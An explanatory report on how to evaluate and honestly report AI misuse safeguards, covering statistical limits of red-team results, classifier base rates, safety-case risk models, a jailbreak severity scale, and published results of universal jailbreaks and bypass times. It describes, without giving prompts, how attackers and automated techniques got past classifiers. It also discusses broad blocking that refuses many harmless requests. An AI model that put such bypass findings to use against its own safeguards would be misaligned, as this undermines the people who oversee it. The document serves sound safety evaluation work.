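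Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is unlikely to be chance, so the difference needs a direct check. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries sent to these two designs. If both designs were equally weak, each of the 15 failures would have had a 24.5% chance of occurring in the exchange classifier's test, and two or fewer would occur there about a quarter of the time. To detect a difference of this size reliably, the team would have needed about 2.2 million queries to each design, based on a sample-size formula for comparing two rates.

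The evidence is better for the newer designs as a group. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older design, a result this favourable would occur only 4 or 5% of the time. But the team changed the rewards and four of the eight questions partway through, and the designs protected different Claude models, so differences between the tests may explain some of the improvement.

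### When nobody finds a way through

No attacker found a way to get all eight answers in that much detail from the final design. Zero failures don't imply a failure rate of zero. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest *p* that the result leaves plausible:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 198,000 attempts produce no successes, the statistical rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate of about one in 66,000. A million further attempts could therefore produce about 15 successes without contradicting the test.

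Even this limit is too optimistic, because the rule holds only if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An attacker whose first 5,000 prompts fail has learned which wordings the classifier blocks, so the next prompt has a better chance. Many prompts are also slight variations on one idea, and if that idea can't work, testing 1,000 variations of it gives little evidence about whether a better idea would succeed.

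The number of attackers may be a more realistic value for *n*. Suppose, for example, that 50 people each try their own approach and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the success rate among similar people could still be as high as 6%. Once someone succeeds, they can reuse or publish the attack, and the safeguard's failure rate per query jumps. An average over earlier queries would not predict this jump.

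In Anthropic's paid testing programme, for example, nobody found an attack that got all eight answers from the two-stage design that had no probe. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Although the programme's result was accurate for its participants, it was a poor guide to what experts could do.

Time is often a more useful measure than queries, because a provider can compare it with the time an attacker might be willing to spend. The final design's one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and the whole test took an estimated 1,736 hours. The Poisson interval for a single failure runs from 0.025 to 5.57, so the true rate could be as high as one in about 310 hours of similar work, or far lower. Hours aren't independent either, because testers learn as they work.

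A test also has to cover the service people will use. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks even when the classifier worked. If a provider tests a classifier on its own and then connects it incorrectly to one of its apps, the recall figure will be accurate for the classifier, but users can still bypass it through that app.

### Ten harmful requests in 100 million

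The failure rate in a red-team test doesn't show how many of the requests a safeguard blocks in ordinary use are harmful. That depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful.

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 10 would help someone build a weapon. Its classifier has 95% recall and blocks 0.05% of all traffic. The blocking rate matches the one in Anthropic's trial, and the other figures are invented.

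The service blocks 100,000,000 × 0.0005 = 50,000 exchanges a day. It catches 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 of the 10 harmful ones, so about one block in 5,300 is correct. If the company reported all 50,000 blocks as attempts to build weapons, it would overstate the number it had stopped by a factor of more than 5,000.

Having people check every block would be impractical. At two minutes each, the checks would take about 1,700 hours a day, a full day's work for more than 200 people, most of whom would never see a real case.

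The provider also can't tell from the number of blocks whether the classifier still works. If it stopped catching anything harmful, the daily total would fall from 50,000 to about 49,990, a change too small to notice. The provider has to measure recall separately, by sending the classifier requests known to be harmful. The result applies only to requests like those.

Counting blocks per account helps considerably. Suppose 5 million people send 20 requests each. If false alarms occurred at random, fewer than one harmless user a day would have three or more blocks, while someone who sent all ten harmful requests would have nine or ten. In reality, false alarms cluster among people such as virologists, who may be blocked every day. A reviewer would still have a much shorter list to check, but repeated blocks would not prove that anyone on it meant harm.

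Nearly 50,000 wrongful blocks a day may be acceptable if a missed request could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave this reason for its broad block on biology in Fable 5.

### What a safety case adds

Engineers in fields such as defence use a safety case to establish whether a product is safe enough to release. Recall, false positives and hours of attack don't show this on their own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a British defence standard that defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

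The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published guidance on collecting the evidence. In AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, a developer takes five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to prevent, who might attack them and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep the other safeguards working over time.
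3. Gather evidence, preferably with outsiders who either run the tests or check them.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows what the finished argument might look like. Its hypothetical developer wants to show that its assistant does not increase the expected amount of large-scale harm by more than a threshold, T. The developer has already found that the model could help cause such harm if it had no safeguards, so it can't argue that the model is too weak to do so.

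The case concerns a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. Experts work out how such a person might use the model, then write a representative set of harmful requests. The choice of attacker limits which claims the results can support, since evidence about lone novices would not justify a claim about a state laboratory.

### How long a bypass takes

A red team then tries to get answers to those requests, and the developer records how many answers each member has obtained after each hour of work. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). Partial scores matter because a jailbreak can make a model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that disguise questions and answers, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack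 and to 49% with the other.

The test attackers should be at least as capable as the people the developer is worried about. Clymer and colleagues would hire skilled contractors, pay them for successful attacks, and exclude company shareholders, who might profit from a good result. The contractors may start with the easiest requests, search the internet for known jailbreaks and use anything a novice could buy on a black market.

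Banning the red team's accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer measures that safeguard separately. It tells testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their score, based on how long another team takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

### From time to expected harm

The next step is to estimate how many attackers the extra time would defeat. Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected harm per year as

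R = *a* × D × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after working for time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people keep trying. The model's contribution to risk, or uplift, is R with the protected model available minus R with no AI model.

Safeguards lower R by delaying success. If a novice would make Q requests a day to an unprotected model, *r* requests take *r*/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(*r*) days, then

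*p*_protected(*r*/Q + E(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/Q)

In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later.

Suppose a novice needs 60 answers for a 10% chance of success and has no chance with fewer (all the figures here are invented). At two requests a day, this takes 30 days with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 90. Ten people try each year, of whom 40% would persist for 30 days and 5% for 90. The expected number of successes per year is

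- 10 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.40 with the unprotected model, and
- 10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.05 with the protected one.

If 0.02 successes a year would happen without any AI model, the protected model adds 0.03 a year, or about one every 33 years. If each success caused $1 billion of damage, the model would add an average of $30 million of damage a year, and the developer would compare that figure with T.

The result depends heavily on how persistent attackers are. If 10% of them rather than 5% would continue for 90 days, the added risk rises from 0.03 to 0.08 successes a year, even with the same safeguards and test results. The developer has to rely on expert judgement for this percentage, because it can't survey people who try to build weapons.

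Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They admit that some of its assumptions are false, such as the assumption that an attacker would send the same requests in the same order whether or not the model had safeguards. They therefore choose pessimistic values throughout, but warn that too much pessimism would cause false alarms and unnecessary costs for developers. The calculation is still more useful than a bare statement that risk is low, because a critic can identify the number they disagree with and see how much it matters.

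### How soon someone finds and fixes it

A safeguard that passes its tests before release may fail later, when many more people attack it. The imaginary developer therefore keeps its red team working after release and pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is heading above T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made every safeguard useless. With their example figures, risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because the novices still had weeks or months of work to do. A developer that needs one month for repairs would have up to two months to notice the problem.

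This simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try, which seems doubtful if the news is widely reported. It also assumes that the harm is slow. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is difficult to make when a few requests can do serious damage. An intimate image of a real person harms that person as soon as somebody shares it, so a provider could not justify a weak image filter by promising to fix it within a month.

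Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon reported a way of prompting the model to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationalities. Anthropic trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July.

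Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure measures recall on one technique and does not predict the classifier's performance against others. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

The bypass may not have been dangerous. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so an attacker who got slightly past them would reach only low-risk material. Counting jailbreaks would give this one the same weight as a universal jailbreak.

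Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with other companies. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. The total score determines a level from 0 to 4, but a jailbreak that adds nothing beyond existing tools gets a 0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers can raise a level but not lower it.

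Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to reveal the flaw then would have been severe, but one that does so today scores 0 because every scanner can detect the flaw. Such a scale could give a safety case a definite trigger for review, such as any jailbreak at level 2 or above. But the draft covers only hacking. Developers also have an interest in giving low scores to jailbreaks of their own products, so an outside body should at least check the scores.

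### How much effort safeguards withstand

AISI has worked with the developers of leading models to test their safeguards. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Some systems have become harder to jailbreak. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the earlier model in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The later one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. However, this compares only one attack on each system, and the time to find a jailbreak can vary greatly even for a single system.

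Progress has also been uneven. Defences against biological misuse are among the strongest, and AISI often found it much easier to get other kinds of forbidden answer from the same model. Some recent systems still failed against simple, widely available jailbreaks. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In a public competition, a model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences.

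More recent tests suggest that skilled attackers can still get past safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

In July the research organisation FAR.AI tested four developers' models under identical conditions, measuring the cost of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of them withstood this particular test and that the other two each failed for under $300. AISI's record suggests that a longer test might have a different result for the two that withstood this one.

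Safeguards that an expert can break in a day may still be worth having. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable models delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare. A provider can support a claim about delay with the number of hours testers needed to break the safeguards, but no number of hours would show that the safeguards can't be broken.

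### Writing the claim

A claim about a safeguard should let readers work out what the test covered. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", on the basis of offline tests and attacks by internal and external testers. This may well be true, but a buyer can't tell from that sentence how many people attacked each model, how long they spent or whether the difference could be due to chance.

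*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report results separately for each major way they offer a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. It also recommends that they publish false positive rates on harmless prompts, report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do, and explain how new findings would change the assessment.

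Suppose a company that runs a hosted model makes this claim:

> Our classifiers prevent the model from helping anyone build a weapon.

No test could support "prevent" or "anyone", and the sentence has no date. With the results that Cunningham and colleagues published for their final design, and invented terms for review, the company could write:

> In tests published in January 2026, paid attackers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons information from the hosted version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. One attack, or 0.005 per thousand attempts (95% interval: 0.0001 to 0.028), got answers to more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. None got answers to all eight. In a trial on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the classifiers flagged 0.05% of requests,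 nearly all of which were probably harmless. We have no figure for laboratory questions, where we expect more false alarms. A similar probe for an earlier model missed about 1.4% of stored attacks, and we expect it to miss a larger share of new ones. These results do not cover state-backed teams, stolen weights or requests spread across several accounts. We will repeat the tests by 1 July 2026, or sooner if we change the model or the classifiers, or if anyone reports an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions.

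If the company has room for only one sentence, it could write: "In about 1,700 hours of trying, paid attackers found one way to get most of the weapons information we tested for."
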